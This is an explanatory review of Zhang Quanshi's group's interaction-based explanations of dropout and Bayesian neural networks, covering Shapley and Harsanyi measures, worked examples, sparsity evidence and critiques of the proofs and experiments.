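# Zhang Quanshi's explanations of dropout, Bayesian neural networks and knowledge distillation

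## How the group measures what a network has learned

A deep neural network is a function with a very large number of weights, which training sets by repeated correction on examples. Engineers use many techniques to improve the trained network, often without agreeing on why they work. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's internal units at each training step. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution instead of a single value for each weight. Knowledge distillation trains one network to copy another. Zhang Quanshi, a computer scientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, leads a group that tries to explain such techniques by measuring what they change in the trained network.

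The group has stated its aims several times in similar words. In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) list the first aim as "explicitly defining, extracting, and counting interactions encoded by a DNN" (a deep neural network). The group wants to use those interactions to explain how well a network generalizes to new data and how well it resists malicious inputs. It also looks for mechanisms common to methods that other people invented separately. The group's ambition has since grown, and in *Towards the first principles of explaining DNNs*, Zhou, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) discuss whether interactions can serve as a first-principles explanation of a network. In the talk *Unified Explanation of DNN Inference Logic & Representation*, Zhang's co-author Deng (2025) also hopes that interactions will help people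 debug and improve networks.

In *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View* (ICLR 2021), Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) argue that dropout weakens interactions. In *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts* (ICML 2023), Ren, Deng and colleagues (2023) argue that Bayesian networks avoid patterns that join many input variables. The group's work on distillation is the oldest of the three. It began with *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge* (CVPR 2020), which *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification* (2022) extended. This work counts "knowledge points", using an entropy measure of how much information about each part of the input a layer discards. It does not measure interactions or use the game theory behind the dropout and Bayesian papers.

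### A network as a game

Cooperative game theory studies how to divide a reward among players who earn it together. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs*, treat each input variable (such as a word or an image patch) as a player and the network's output score as the reward. For a classifier, the reward is the score of the correct class. The dropout paper also applies this approach inside the network, where the players are the units of a hidden layer and the game is everything after that layer.

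A game needs a score for every set of players, including sets from which most players are missing. A network can't run with a missing variable because it expects a value in every slot, so the group masks the variable by replacing it with a fixed baseline value meant to represent absence. In the dropout paper, the baseline is the average pixel value for a pixel and zero for a hidden unit. The notation v(S) denotes the score when the variables in the set S keep their real values and all others are at their baselines. Then v(N) is the ordinary output on all n variables, and v(∅) is the output with everything masked.

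The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, gives player i the average of what i adds to the score over all groups it could join:

$$\phi(i)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The weights come from adding the players in random order and averaging how much the score changes when i is added. The values of all players add up to v(N) − v(∅).

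One number per variable hides how variables combine. In "he is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" mean "novice" only together. For such cases the group uses an index that Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens defined in 1999. Fix a context S, meaning the set of other variables left unmasked, and ask how much more i and j add jointly than separately:

$$\Delta v(S,i,j)=g_i(S\cup\{j\})-g_i(S)$$

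where g_i(T) = v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) is what i adds to the score of a set T. Written out in scores, Δv is the score with both variables unmasked, minus the two scores with only one of them unmasked, plus the score with neither.

The pairwise interaction is the average of this quantity over contexts, with Shapley weights:

$$I(i,j)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta v(S,i,j)$$

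Equivalently, it is the change in i's Shapley value when j is present rather than masked. A positive value means that the pair cooperates, and a negative one that the two variables get in each other's way or repeat each other. The group also splits the average by context size. If I⁽ˢ⁾(i,j) is the plain mean of Δv over contexts of exactly s variables, then

$$I(i,j)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{s=0}^{n-2}I^{(s)}(i,j)$$

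The later papers mostly use a different quantity, the Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi. It belongs to a whole set of variables rather than to a pair:

$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

The alternating signs remove what the smaller sets inside S already contribute. This leaves the part of the output that appears only when every variable in S is present, so the group interprets it as a logical AND. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, give the example of "take it easy", whose three words jointly push a language network towards the meaning "calm down". They call a set with a large dividend an interactive concept, though the definition does not require it to match a concept that a person would recognise.

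"Order" has two senses in these papers. The order of an interactive concept is the number of variables in S. The order of a pairwise interaction is the size s of the context, not counting i and j.

### An example with three variables

Suppose someone runs a network with three input variables on all eight masked versions of one input. The dividends are calculated with the formula from invented scores.

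| Variables present | Score v(S) | Dividend I(S) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 8 | 3 |

Variables 1 and 2 score 1 each alone and 5 together, so I(12) = 5 − 1 − 1 = 3. For the full set, I(123) = 8 − 5 − 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3. The network adds I(123) only when all three variables are present, and variable 3 contributes nothing in any other way.

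The pairwise interaction of variables 1 and 2 has two possible contexts. Δv is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3 when variable 3 is masked and 8 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 6 when it is present. Each context has a Shapley weight of ½, so I(1,2) = 4.5.

The 6 is I(12) + I(123), because unmasking variable 3 adds the triple's effect to the pair's. Averaging 3 and 6 therefore gives I(1,2) = I(12) + I(123)/2. In general, the interaction between i and j is the sum of the dividends of all sets that contain both, each divided by one less than the number of variables in the set. The dropout paper and the Bayesian paper use different measures, both built from these dividends.

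The pairwise number loses information because it mixes the effects of pairs and triples. A network with I(12) = 4.5 and no triple would also score 4.5. If I(123) were −6 instead of 3, the pairwise interaction would be 0, although 1 and 2 affect each other strongly in both contexts. Splitting by context size recovers some of this information (3 for s = 0 and 6 for s = 1), but still averages over all contexts of the same size.

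### Do a few interactions suffice?

The dividends of all subsets of S add up to v(S). In the table, they add up to 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 for variables 1 and 2, and to 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8 for all three. Ren and colleagues prove this for all 2ⁿ masked inputs and present it as a guarantee that the explanation is faithful to the network.

The formula that recovers the scores from the dividends is an identity, so it holds for any function, including an untrained network or a table of random numbers. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025), which does not come from Zhang's group, gives the same pair of formulas for set functions under their mathematical name, the Möbius transform. The transform converts 2ⁿ scores into 2ⁿ dividends and back. The empirical claim is that in a trained network nearly all the dividends are close to zero, so a few of them reproduce the scores.

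The group's counts are fairly consistent. In 2021 Ren and colleagues needed 10 to 100 patterns for most of their networks. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) reports about 20 to 80 salient concepts per input, counting a concept as salient if it is more than 5% as strong as the strongest one. In 2024 Ren and colleagues used ten words from each of 1,000 sentences and found averages of about 29, 51 and 30 salient interactions in three language models, out of 1,024 possible. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, August 2026) reports averages between 10.2 and 79.1 across image networks, a 3D network and language models of up to 14 billion parameters. The top 100 interactions reproduced the outputs on all masked inputs with an R² of 0.997 (1 would be a perfect match). *Cross-LLM Consistency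 in Inference* (2026) puts the usual number for language models a little higher, at 50 to 150.

A hundred terms is less sparse than it sounds when there are only ten variables. It is enough to include all 10 single variables and all 45 pairs, with 45 terms left for larger sets. The R² is good evidence that the networks respond to masking in a fairly simple way, but weaker evidence that they use a short list of symbolic rules.

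The group also has a proof of sparsity, under conditions. In the version by Ren and colleagues there are three:

- No interaction joins more than M variables.
- The network's average score rises as more variables are unmasked.
- The average score does not collapse under masking. With m′ of m variables left, it stays above (m′/m)ᵖ times its former level, for some constant p.

The number of salient interactions of each order then grows at most roughly like n to the power p, instead of exponentially. On the three language models, p averaged between 1.11 and 1.18, and 84.5% to 89.9% of inputs met the second condition. The resulting bounds (184 to 293) were several times the real counts. Inputs that failed the second condition had somewhat more salient interactions, but still few (43 to 80 on average), so the conditions can't be the whole reason for the sparsity.

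The bound is weak when dividends cancel. The second and third conditions constrain only averages, which can stay moderate even when large positive and negative dividends offset each other. The bound therefore contains a factor η, the share of the total effect that survives cancellation, and it becomes useless as η approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in 2026 that they have not derived how η behaves, but they measured it and found that it exceeded 0.1 for 96.6% of inputs to language models and 86.9% of inputs to image networks. These results are reassuring, but measuring η requires extracting all the interactions, and the salient ones can then be counted directly.

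Some functions are not sparse in this sense. Ren and colleagues list several, including a network that judges whether a string holds an odd or even number of 1s. An OR is another example. If any one of ten blue patches is enough to recognise sky, expressing that rule takes 1,023 dividends of equal size and alternating sign. To address this, the group added OR interactions to the AND ones and used an optimiser to divide the output between the two kinds so that the total strength of all interactions is as small as possible. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this objective is designed to encourage sparsity, and the optimiser has about twice as many candidate effects as there are outputs to match. Part of the sparsity therefore comes from the extraction, but not all of it, because a table of random scores would not in general shrink to eighty terms under the same treatment.

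The group itself reported the most damaging result for the AND-OR version. In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran the extraction twice on the same language network (BERT) and the same sentence, changing only the optimiser's starting point. The two lists of top interactions overlapped by 21%. They conclude that sparsity alone is not enough, and propose keeping interactions that several networks share. Counting what a network has learned requires a list that stays the same between runs. Plain dividends and pairwise interactions don't have this problem, since their formulas give one answer once the baseline is fixed.

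Outside support comes mainly from Berkeley. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes sparse interactions and uses them to explain language models on inputs of up to about 1,000 words or sentences. It reconstructs the outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score each word separately. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that about 200 coefficients were enough for image captions and for film reviews of 256 to 512 words, a much harder setting than ten chosen words.

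The Berkeley coefficients, unlike dividends, belong to a Fourier expansion, which is built from parities (whether an odd or even number of these words are masked) rather than ANDs. Kang and colleagues chose it because dividends amplify noise, so much that an earlier algorithm based on them failed in practice. Ren and colleagues derive the same weakness, showing that the variance of random noise in the output is multiplied by 2 to the power |S| in the dividend of S. Since a parity over d variables turns into 2ᵈ AND terms, a function with a few interactions among a few variables in one expansion is fairly sparse in the other. Butler and colleagues also found that large interactions usually come with their own subsets, as they would if a handful of AND patterns were written in Fourier form. These results give good independent support to the loose claim that a few small combinations of inputs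 dominate, but the exact value of any one high-order dividend is much less reliable.

### Baselines and cost

Everything so far depends on masking, and a poor baseline creates interactions that aren't there. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) show this in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* with the function w(p − 2)(q − 3) at p = 3, q = 4. With baselines of 2 and 3, where each factor vanishes, the function has one pattern, {p, q}, and each variable gets a Shapley value of w/2. With baselines of 1 and 1, it has four patterns with effects 2w, −4w, −3w and 6w, and the Shapley values become −w and 0. A set of m wrong baselines can split one pattern into as many as 2ᵐ.

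On real images, they measured how much of the original effects a baseline leaves behind, plus the new effects it introduces. For the CIFAR-10 image set, this ratio was 0.66 with zeros, 0.80 with average values and 0.73 with blurring, compared with 0.12 for a baseline learned by their own method. But their method looks for the baseline that makes the explanation simplest, so the simplicity of the result is partly by design. Ren and colleagues say in their 2021 paper on sparse concepts that sparsity depends on the baseline as well as on the network, and that they tune the baseline to increase it. Outside the group, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely offer a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change which variables get credit. A baseline is easiest to choose for hidden units, because dropout also sets them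 to zero.

The other limit is the amount of computation. Finding all the dividends for ten variables takes 1,024 runs of the network per input. For 25 variables it takes about 33.5 million, which Zhang and colleagues call intractable, so when they needed to cover a whole image of 25 blocks, they merged the blocks into 13 variables. Elsewhere they picked the ten most active blocks of an image and left the rest visible, or chose meaningful phrases from a text by hand. The dividends then describe how the network responds to those ten pieces with the rest in view. Computing pairwise interactions exactly is NP-hard and infeasible for large numbers of variables, so Zhang and colleagues estimate them by sampling contexts in the dropout paper. Kang and colleagues' method needs far fewer runs, about 20,000 for 100 variables, but it can fail where the interactions are not sparse.

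### Another use of the measure: adversarial transferability

The group has also applied interactions to adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, deliberate disturbance that makes a network err. Some of them "transfer", meaning they also fool networks other than the one the attacker built them against, and researchers had proposed many separate methods for making them transfer better. Here the players are the units of the disturbance. The group reported that weaker interactions between those units go along with better transfer. The survey *Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) lists this finding among the field's results. According to a summary by Ren and colleagues, a later paper from the group proved that twelve of the methods all reduce these interactions.

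This is an example of the group's third aim, finding one mechanism behind a dozen separate inventions. But the methods could share an effect and still work for some other reason. Zhang's group tested this for dropout by penalising the interactions directly and checking whether the benefit followed.

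## Dropout as a way of weakening interactions

Dropout began as a remedy for overfitting, in which a network learns details of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, removed each hidden unit with probability 0.5 every time they showed the network a training example. At test time they put all the units back and halved their outgoing weights to compensate. On the MNIST set of handwritten digits, the best published result for a standard network was 160 test errors. Dropout reduced this to about 130, and to about 110 when they also dropped a fifth of the input pixels.

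Dropout's inventors attributed its benefit to reduced "co-adaptation" between units. Without dropout, a unit may become useful only in combination with several specific others, and such combinations may fit the training data but fail on new data. With dropout, a unit can't rely on particular neighbours, so it has to be useful alongside many different sets of units. They also described dropout as a computationally efficient way to average a huge number of networks that share weights. Zhang and colleagues set out to measure co-adaptation as the pairwise interaction between units in the layer where dropout acts, and they claim that dropout weakens this interaction.

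### The proof

Take two units i and j and a context of s other units. Their interaction in that context is the sum of the Harsanyi dividends of all patterns that contain i, j and any of the context units. Group these patterns by the number q of context units they need. A context of s units has C(s,q) subsets of size q, so the average interaction over contexts of size s is

$$I^{(s)}(i,j)=\sum_{q=0}^{s}\binom{s}{q}J^{(q)}(i,j)$$

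where J⁽q⁾ is the average dividend of the patterns that consist of i, j and q others.

If dropout leaves r of the s context units, any pattern that needs a missing unit can't occur, so the share of patterns needing q context units that survive is C(r,q)/C(s,q). With s = 4 and r = 2, the pattern of i and j alone is untouched. Half of the patterns that need one context unit survive, one in six of those that need two, and none of those that need three or four. This counting step of the proof is sound. The number of surviving units, r, is random, and if p is the dropout rate, the average share of patterns that survive is (1 − p)^q.

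In the earlier three-variable example, dropping variable 3 half the time cuts the average interaction of variables 1 and 2 from 6 to 4.5.

The ordinary pairwise interaction of 1 and 2 was also 4.5, because with only one context variable both calculations weight the same two contexts equally. With more variables they differ. Shapley weights give each context size the same total weight, while dropout at rate 0.5 gives each individual context the same weight. The Banzhaf value, another index from game theory, also weights every context equally. Zhang and colleagues argue that dropout therefore trains the network on the combinations that the Banzhaf version of the interaction depends on, which should make that version smoother. They also found that the Shapley and Banzhaf interactions were closely related during training. The weights match exactly, but the match only concerns which contexts appear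 in training, so it doesn't explain why the interactions would shrink.

### Two gaps

Zhang and colleagues infer that fewer patterns give a smaller sum by assuming that most of the terms have the same sign. When that assumption fails, dropout can strengthen the interaction. Suppose the average effect is 1 for q = 0, −0.2 for q = 1 and zero beyond that. The interaction is then 1 − 4 × 0.2 = 0.2 with four context units and 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6 with two, so dropping two of the units triples it.

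Redundant units behave like this too. If any one of several units is enough to trigger an output of 1, two of them have no interaction as long as a third is present, since neither adds anything. If all the others are removed, the two have an interaction of −1.

The paper's measurements suggest that mixed signs are common. In the proof, the interaction with r surviving context units is the ordinary interaction of order r, where order means context size. The claimed reduction therefore requires interactions to get stronger as the context grows. But in two image networks, VGG-11 and VGG-19, Zhang and colleagues found that low-order components made up the main part of the interaction strength. A sum of terms that all share a sign can't shrink as terms are added, so the assumption of a shared sign must fail for many pairs of units. The paper doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows from its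 formulas.

In later work from the group, *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021) found that interactions between input variables were strong when the context held less than a tenth or more than nine tenths of the variables, and weak when it held about half. If hidden units follow the same pattern, dropout at rate 0.5 weakens interactions in nearly full contexts by making those contexts half full, but may strengthen interactions in contexts that started half full.

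The other gap is that the proof applies to masking units in a fixed function, but training changes the function, and all the units are active at test time. Training with dropout could in principle strengthen the network's fragile patterns to compensate for how rarely they occur. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether dropout produces networks with weaker interactions.

In the experiments, dropout at a rate of 0.5 reduced interaction strength by 61% in AlexNet (an older image network) and 13% in VGG-11, both trained on CIFAR-10 images, and by 35% in the language network BERT. The image figures come from a sample of ten images, with 500 sampled contexts for each interaction, but strength fell in every network tested. The proof's conclusion therefore seems to hold in practice, though the proof doesn't explain why.

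### Interactions and overfitting

Weaker interactions help only if strong ones have something to do with overfitting. To test this, Zhang and colleagues gave 5% of the training images random wrong labels and trained networks until the training loss was almost zero. No general rule predicts a random label, so the network must have memorised these images. They had stronger interactions than the correctly labelled ones on all three image sets:

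| Image set | Mislabelled (×10⁻³) | Ordinary (×10⁻³) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (digits) | 3.64 | 2.17 |
| CelebA (faces) | 11.7 | 6.46 |
| Tiny ImageNet (objects) | 2.89 | 2.57 |

The gap is large for digits and faces and small for objects. It could be an artefact of how the paper scales interactions. For datasets with more than two classes, the paper divides each image's interaction by the difference between the score of the image's class and the average score of the other classes. If a network is less confident about images it had to memorise, this division alone would make their interactions look stronger. Even if the gap is real, the result is a correlation, and random labels are an extreme kind of overfitting.

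The more direct test is to penalise interactions during training. The interaction loss adds the average of |I(i,j)| over pairs of hidden units to the usual training objective, multiplied by a weight λ. To keep the cost down, at each step the group samples two separate sets A and B, each with 5% of the layer's units, and a random context S from the rest. The penalty is then

$$\bigl[v(S\cup A\cup B)-v(S\cup A)-v(S\cup B)+v(S)\bigr]^2$$

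which needs only four evaluations of the later layers. To justify replacing the absolute average with a square, the group assumes that the effect varies across contexts along a bell curve and stays close to zero.

Squaring the effects stops positive and negative ones from cancelling, so the penalty captures more than the interaction it replaces. If two units have an effect of +1 in half their contexts and −1 in the other half, their pairwise interaction is zero, but the penalty is 1. The loss therefore pushes the later layers towards adding up the contributions of separate units, which is a stricter condition than having weak interactions on average.

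Zhang and colleagues trained AlexNet and VGG-11 on 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, so that the networks would overfit. Dropout and the loss acted at the same place in the network.

| Training | AlexNet accuracy | AlexNet interaction (×10⁻⁷) | VGG-11 accuracy | VGG-11 interaction (×10⁻⁷) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 66.2% | 21.73 | 61.9% | 9.26 |
| Dropout, rate 0.1 | 67.1% | 15.90 | 61.7% | 9.21 |
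| Dropout, rate 0.5 | 67.5% | 8.39 | 60.9% | 8.01 |
| Dropout, rate 0.9 | 57.0% | 3.93 | 28.5% | 2.69 |
| Loss, λ = 50 | 69.2% | 1.40 | 63.9% | 0.08 |
| Loss, λ = 500 | 70.0% | 0.50 | 65.9% | 0.02 |
| Loss, λ = 1,000 | 64.3% | 0.23 | 66.3% | 0.01 |

The AlexNet results fit the theory fairly well. Moderate dropout weakens interactions and raises accuracy, and the loss weakens interactions further and raises accuracy more. Using either method too strongly does harm, which the group attributes to underfitting.

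In VGG-11, dropout weakened interactions and lowered accuracy at every rate tested, so weaker interactions are not enough for a benefit. Dropout may also do damage, for instance by adding noise, and in VGG-11 the damage may have outweighed the gain. The success of the interaction loss in the same network is some evidence for this. But if so, the change in interactions doesn't predict whether dropout will help, as an explanation of its benefit should.

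VGG-11 is one of several exceptions. Across the paper's eleven combinations of network and image set, dropout at rate 0.5 raised accuracy in five, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in one. The group attributes the declines in ResNets to a known conflict between dropout and batch normalisation (a step that rescales a layer's activity during training), but three of the five declines were in VGG networks. Training with the loss at its best setting gave higher accuracy than plain training in all eleven combinations.

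The results for BERT were similar. On 10% of SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, it scored 76.3% with plain training, 77.1% with dropout and 78.0% with the best penalty weight. At a lower penalty weight it scored 77.1%, the same as with dropout, although the loss had removed more than 99% of the interaction strength and dropout only about a third. This suggests that weaker interactions don't fully explain dropout's gain, because the much greater weakening at this penalty weight didn't change the score.

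The comparison also slightly favors the loss, because the group tried several penalty weights and compared the best one with dropout at a single place in the network. When they moved dropout to just before AlexNet's first fully connected layer, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 69.4%, close to the 70.0% achieved with the loss. Moving dropout didn't fix its poor result on VGG-11. Training with the loss took 23 minutes instead of 11 for AlexNet, and 29 instead of 12 for VGG-11.

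The loss improved every image network at one or more settings, which shows that a penalty on interactions can reduce overfitting. The results do not establish whether dropout works in the same way. The experiments also lack a comparable penalty on something else, which would help show whether the interactions themselves matter.

### An independent account

Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021) reached a similar view from statistics in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, first posted in July 2020, two months before Zhang's group posted its paper. They note that N variables can form C(N,k) interactions of k variables, which grows rapidly with k, so a flexible network has far more complicated patterns to pick up by accident than simple ones. Dropout at rate p leaves all k variables of an interaction in place with probability (1 − p)^k, which shrinks as k grows. Zhang's proof uses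 the same calculation, except that Zhang's group assumes i and j are present and counts only the other q variables.

The two rates cancel only partially at low orders, although Lengerich and colleagues write that they "effectively cancel". With 25 variables and a dropout rate of 0.5, the number of possible interactions times the survival probability still rises from 12.5 for single variables to 75 for pairs and about 288 for triples, and peaks at about 4,200 for sets of eight. Without dropout the peak would be 5.2 million, so dropout greatly reduces the numerical advantage of higher-order interactions but doesn't remove it.

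Their theory comes closer than Zhang's to explaining training. They show that dropout also multiplies the average training signal from a k-variable interaction by (1 − p)^k, apart from a term that averages out over the data. In effect, the network learns complicated patterns at a lower learning rate. This result describes individual training steps rather than the final network, but it gives a reason why a trained network should end up with fewer such patterns.

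They also measure interactions differently. They split the network's function over the whole data distribution into parts due to single variables, pairs, triples and so on, where each part contains only what the smaller ones can't explain. They estimate these parts by fitting decision trees of increasing depth to the network's outputs. The definition uses no baseline, though the result depends on how the data are distributed.

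In one experiment they trained networks on 1,500 examples with 25 inputs and a target of pure noise, so that anything a network learned was spurious. With 32 units per layer, dropping inputs and dropping hidden units both reduced the learned effects, especially the higher-order ones. With 128 units per layer, dropping inputs still reduced these effects, but dropping hidden units had only a small impact on the interactions between inputs. This result is a problem for any account of ordinary dropout, which acts mainly on hidden units. Their theory predicts it, because hidden-unit dropout penalises combinations of hidden units, and a wide network can express an interaction between many inputs using few hidden units.

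They also tested whether dropout does harm when the real pattern is an interaction. They added k random features to a set of newsgroup posts, along with a new class that was correct only when all k features exceeded 0.5. They report that the best dropout rate fell from 0.375 for k = 1 to 0.25 for k = 2 and 0.125 for k = 3. The evidence is weak, because the accuracy differences behind this trend are mostly about as small as the variation between runs. On New York bicycle-hire data, where demand depends on combinations such as hour and weekday, the best rate was zero. This fits their account, but the dataset is also large, which reduces the risk of overfitting and so the need for dropout.

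The two papers' findings are compatible, although Lengerich's group stresses high orders and Zhang's found that low orders dominate. Dropout can remove a larger share of the complicated patterns while most of the strength, and so most of the total reduction, lies in simple ones. Part of the difference also comes from the definition of "order", which is the number of variables in a pattern for Lengerich's group and the size of the context for Zhang's. Zhang's group has since moved closer to Lengerich's wording. In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe the earlier dropout work as showing that dropout suppresses "high-order interactions". They also report the U shape in transformers and 3D networks, so the finding that low orders dominate does not hold in general.

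### A rival explanation, and dropout today

Dropout can also help when hidden units don't interact. In *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, Mori and Mignacco (2025) derived exact equations for a network with one hidden layer that learns from noisy labels. Each hidden unit learns some of the true signal and some noise. Units that always train together tend to learn the same noise, so their errors add up. Dropout sometimes trains them separately, so their errors differ and partly cancel in the output. Each unit learns the signal less well, but the network improves. The best dropout rate rises with the amount of label noise and is close to zero when there is none, which agrees with the link that Zhang's group found between wrong labels and overfitting.

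The output of this network is the sum of its hidden units, so by Zhang's measure the interaction between any two of them is zero, with or without dropout. Because dropout still helps, its benefit here must come from something other than weaker interactions between the units it removes. Mori and Mignacco don't make this comparison, and their network is much simpler than the ones Zhang's group trained.

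Developers of large language models have mostly stopped using dropout. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, note that the usual rate fell from 0.5 in 2012 to 0.1 in BERT and GPT-2, and that reports on recent open models such as LLaMA don't mention dropout. These models typically see each text once, so they are unlikely to overfit. In tests with BERT and two sizes of the Pythia model, training without dropout gave lower loss and better results on grammar and question answering. Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Drop Dropout*, confirm that developers have largely abandoned ordinary dropout for pretraining. They revive a version that skips whole layers, mainly because it saves up to 25% of the training computation.

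Random masking still helps when data are scarce and the model has to train on them repeatedly. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models repeatedly on the same 100 million words and word pieces, and added a second objective in which the model predicts the next word from a randomly masked text. This lowered the loss on new text at every model size, even with a strong penalty on large weights, and the gain grew from about 0.006 for the smallest model to 0.03 for the largest. They estimate that with somewhat larger data sets, adding the objective is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. Zhang's account would predict this pattern, since a model that hardly overfits has few spurious interactions to lose, but so would any theory in which dropout works by limiting overfitting.

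## Why Bayesian neural networks avoid complex patterns

Dropout randomly removes units from a network, while a Bayesian neural network (BNN) has random weights. In the Bayesian paper, Ren and colleagues study the "mean-field variational" type, where each weight has an independent Gaussian distribution with its own mean and variance. They exclude other types, including networks that use dropout to approximate Bayesian inference. They claim that noisy weights make a network less likely to encode high-order interactive concepts, where order is the number of input variables in the concept.

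Training adjusts the means and variances to minimise

$$-\mathbb{E}_{W\sim q}[\log p(D\mid W)]+\mathrm{KL}[q(W)\,\|\,p(W)]$$

where q is the distribution over the weights, D is the training data and p(W) is a prior, which the group sets to mean 0 and variance 1 for every weight. The first term is the usual classification loss, averaged over weights drawn from q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior. For one weight with mean μ and standard deviation δ, it equals ½(μ² + δ² − 1 − ln δ²). Once δ is small, halving it adds about 0.69 to the loss, so training makes a weight precise only where the precision improves the fit by more than that.

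To make a prediction, the BNN draws several sets of weights from q, runs the network with each set and averages the resulting class probabilities. Ren and colleagues drew ten sets in their comparisons with ordinary networks.

### Replacing weight noise with input noise

Interactions are hard to analyse in a BNN because every weight is random, so Ren and colleagues approximate it with an ordinary network. They set this network's weights to the BNN's mean weights and add Gaussian noise to its inputs and lower layers. They tune the noise one layer at a time, first choosing the input noise that best reproduces the BNN's first-layer activity, then the first-layer noise that best reproduces its second-layer activity, and so on.

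Ren, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Neural Networks Tend to Ignore Complex and Sensitive Concepts*, the preprint of the paper, give the remaining divergence from the BNN in the last layer:

| Network and data | Imitation | Crude baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5-layer network, MNIST digits | 0.16 | 21.38 |
| LeNet (a small image network), CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 19.68 |
| 8-layer network, Census income data | 0.11 | 4.79 |
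| 8-layer network, TV news data | 0.16 | 4.50 |

Only experiments support this step, and their baseline is weak. The baseline gives every unit in the layer the same mean and variance, while the imitation starts from the BNN's own mean weights. Part of the gap between them may therefore only reflect differences in the units' average activity.

The divergence also ignores dependence between units, which differs between weight noise and input noise. In a BNN's first layer, each unit has its own independent weights, so for a given input the noise in one unit is independent of the noise in another. Noise on an input variable reaches all the units and makes their errors correlated. A small divergence therefore can't rule out that this difference matters.

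### Why larger concepts are less stable

Ren and colleagues next consider noise on the inputs alone. They mask a variable by moving it a fixed distance τ towards its average value. They write a concept's effect as a Taylor expansion around the fully masked input and, in the simplest case, keep only the term of lowest degree. The effect is then a product with one factor per variable. Each factor is 1 when the variable has its real value, 0 when it is masked, and 1 ± ε/τ when noise shifts it by ε.

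If the noise has standard deviation σ, each factor has mean 1 and mean square 1 + (σ/τ)². The factors are independent, so the mean squares multiply, and the variance of the concept's effect is

$$\mathrm{Var}[I(S)]=U_S^2\left[\left(1+(\sigma/\tau)^2\right)^{|S|}-1\right]$$

where U_S is the effect without noise. Ren and colleagues describe this as exponential growth with order, but how steep it is depends on σ/τ. At σ/τ = 0.1, a concept of order 10 has about 10.5 times the variance of an equally strong concept of order 1, which is close to linear growth. At σ/τ = 0.5 it has about 33 times the variance.

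Their test used σ = 0.05 and τ = 0.5, a ratio of 0.1. They report that the average variance rose exponentially with order, both in this test and when they sampled weights from the BNNs. The simple formula doesn't predict a steep rise at this noise level, so something else must contribute.

Higher-degree Taylor terms could make the variance grow faster as variables are added. A further theorem covers these terms, but for squared terms at this noise level it guarantees only that each added variable multiplies the variance by at least 1.02, a minimum increase of about 20% for nine added variables. The Harsanyi dividend also amplifies noise, which could be another source of the growth. That would make high-order effects look unstable even in a network that had no particular difficulty with large combinations of variables.

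The order also counts different things in the formula and the experiments. Ren and colleagues treat noise in a hidden layer as noise on the next layer's inputs, so for that noise the formula describes concepts that join hidden units, whereas the experiments measure concepts that join input variables.

### What a network learns from noisy concepts

Ren and colleagues then ask how strongly training would develop each concept. They write the output as a sum of strengths U_S multiplied by activations C_S. An activation is 1 when all the concept's variables are present and 0 when any is masked, and it fluctuates around 1 under noise. They take a single training input with correct output y and find the strengths that minimise the average squared error. If the activations of different concepts are independent, the solution is

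$$|U_S|\propto\frac{|\mathbb{E}[C_S]|}{\mathrm{Var}[C_S]}$$

This is like giving the steadiest instruments the most weight when combining readings from several. With the lowest-degree term and σ/τ = 0.1, a concept of order 10 gets about a tenth of the strength of a single variable.

That large difference comes partly from using only one training input. All the concepts contribute to the same target, so a stable concept can always replace an unstable one. If only one concept is available to produce y, the same regression gives it a strength of y/(1 + (σ/τ)²)^|S|, which is 0.99y at order 1 and 0.91y at order 10. Real data presumably fall in between, since only some complex patterns have simple substitutes.

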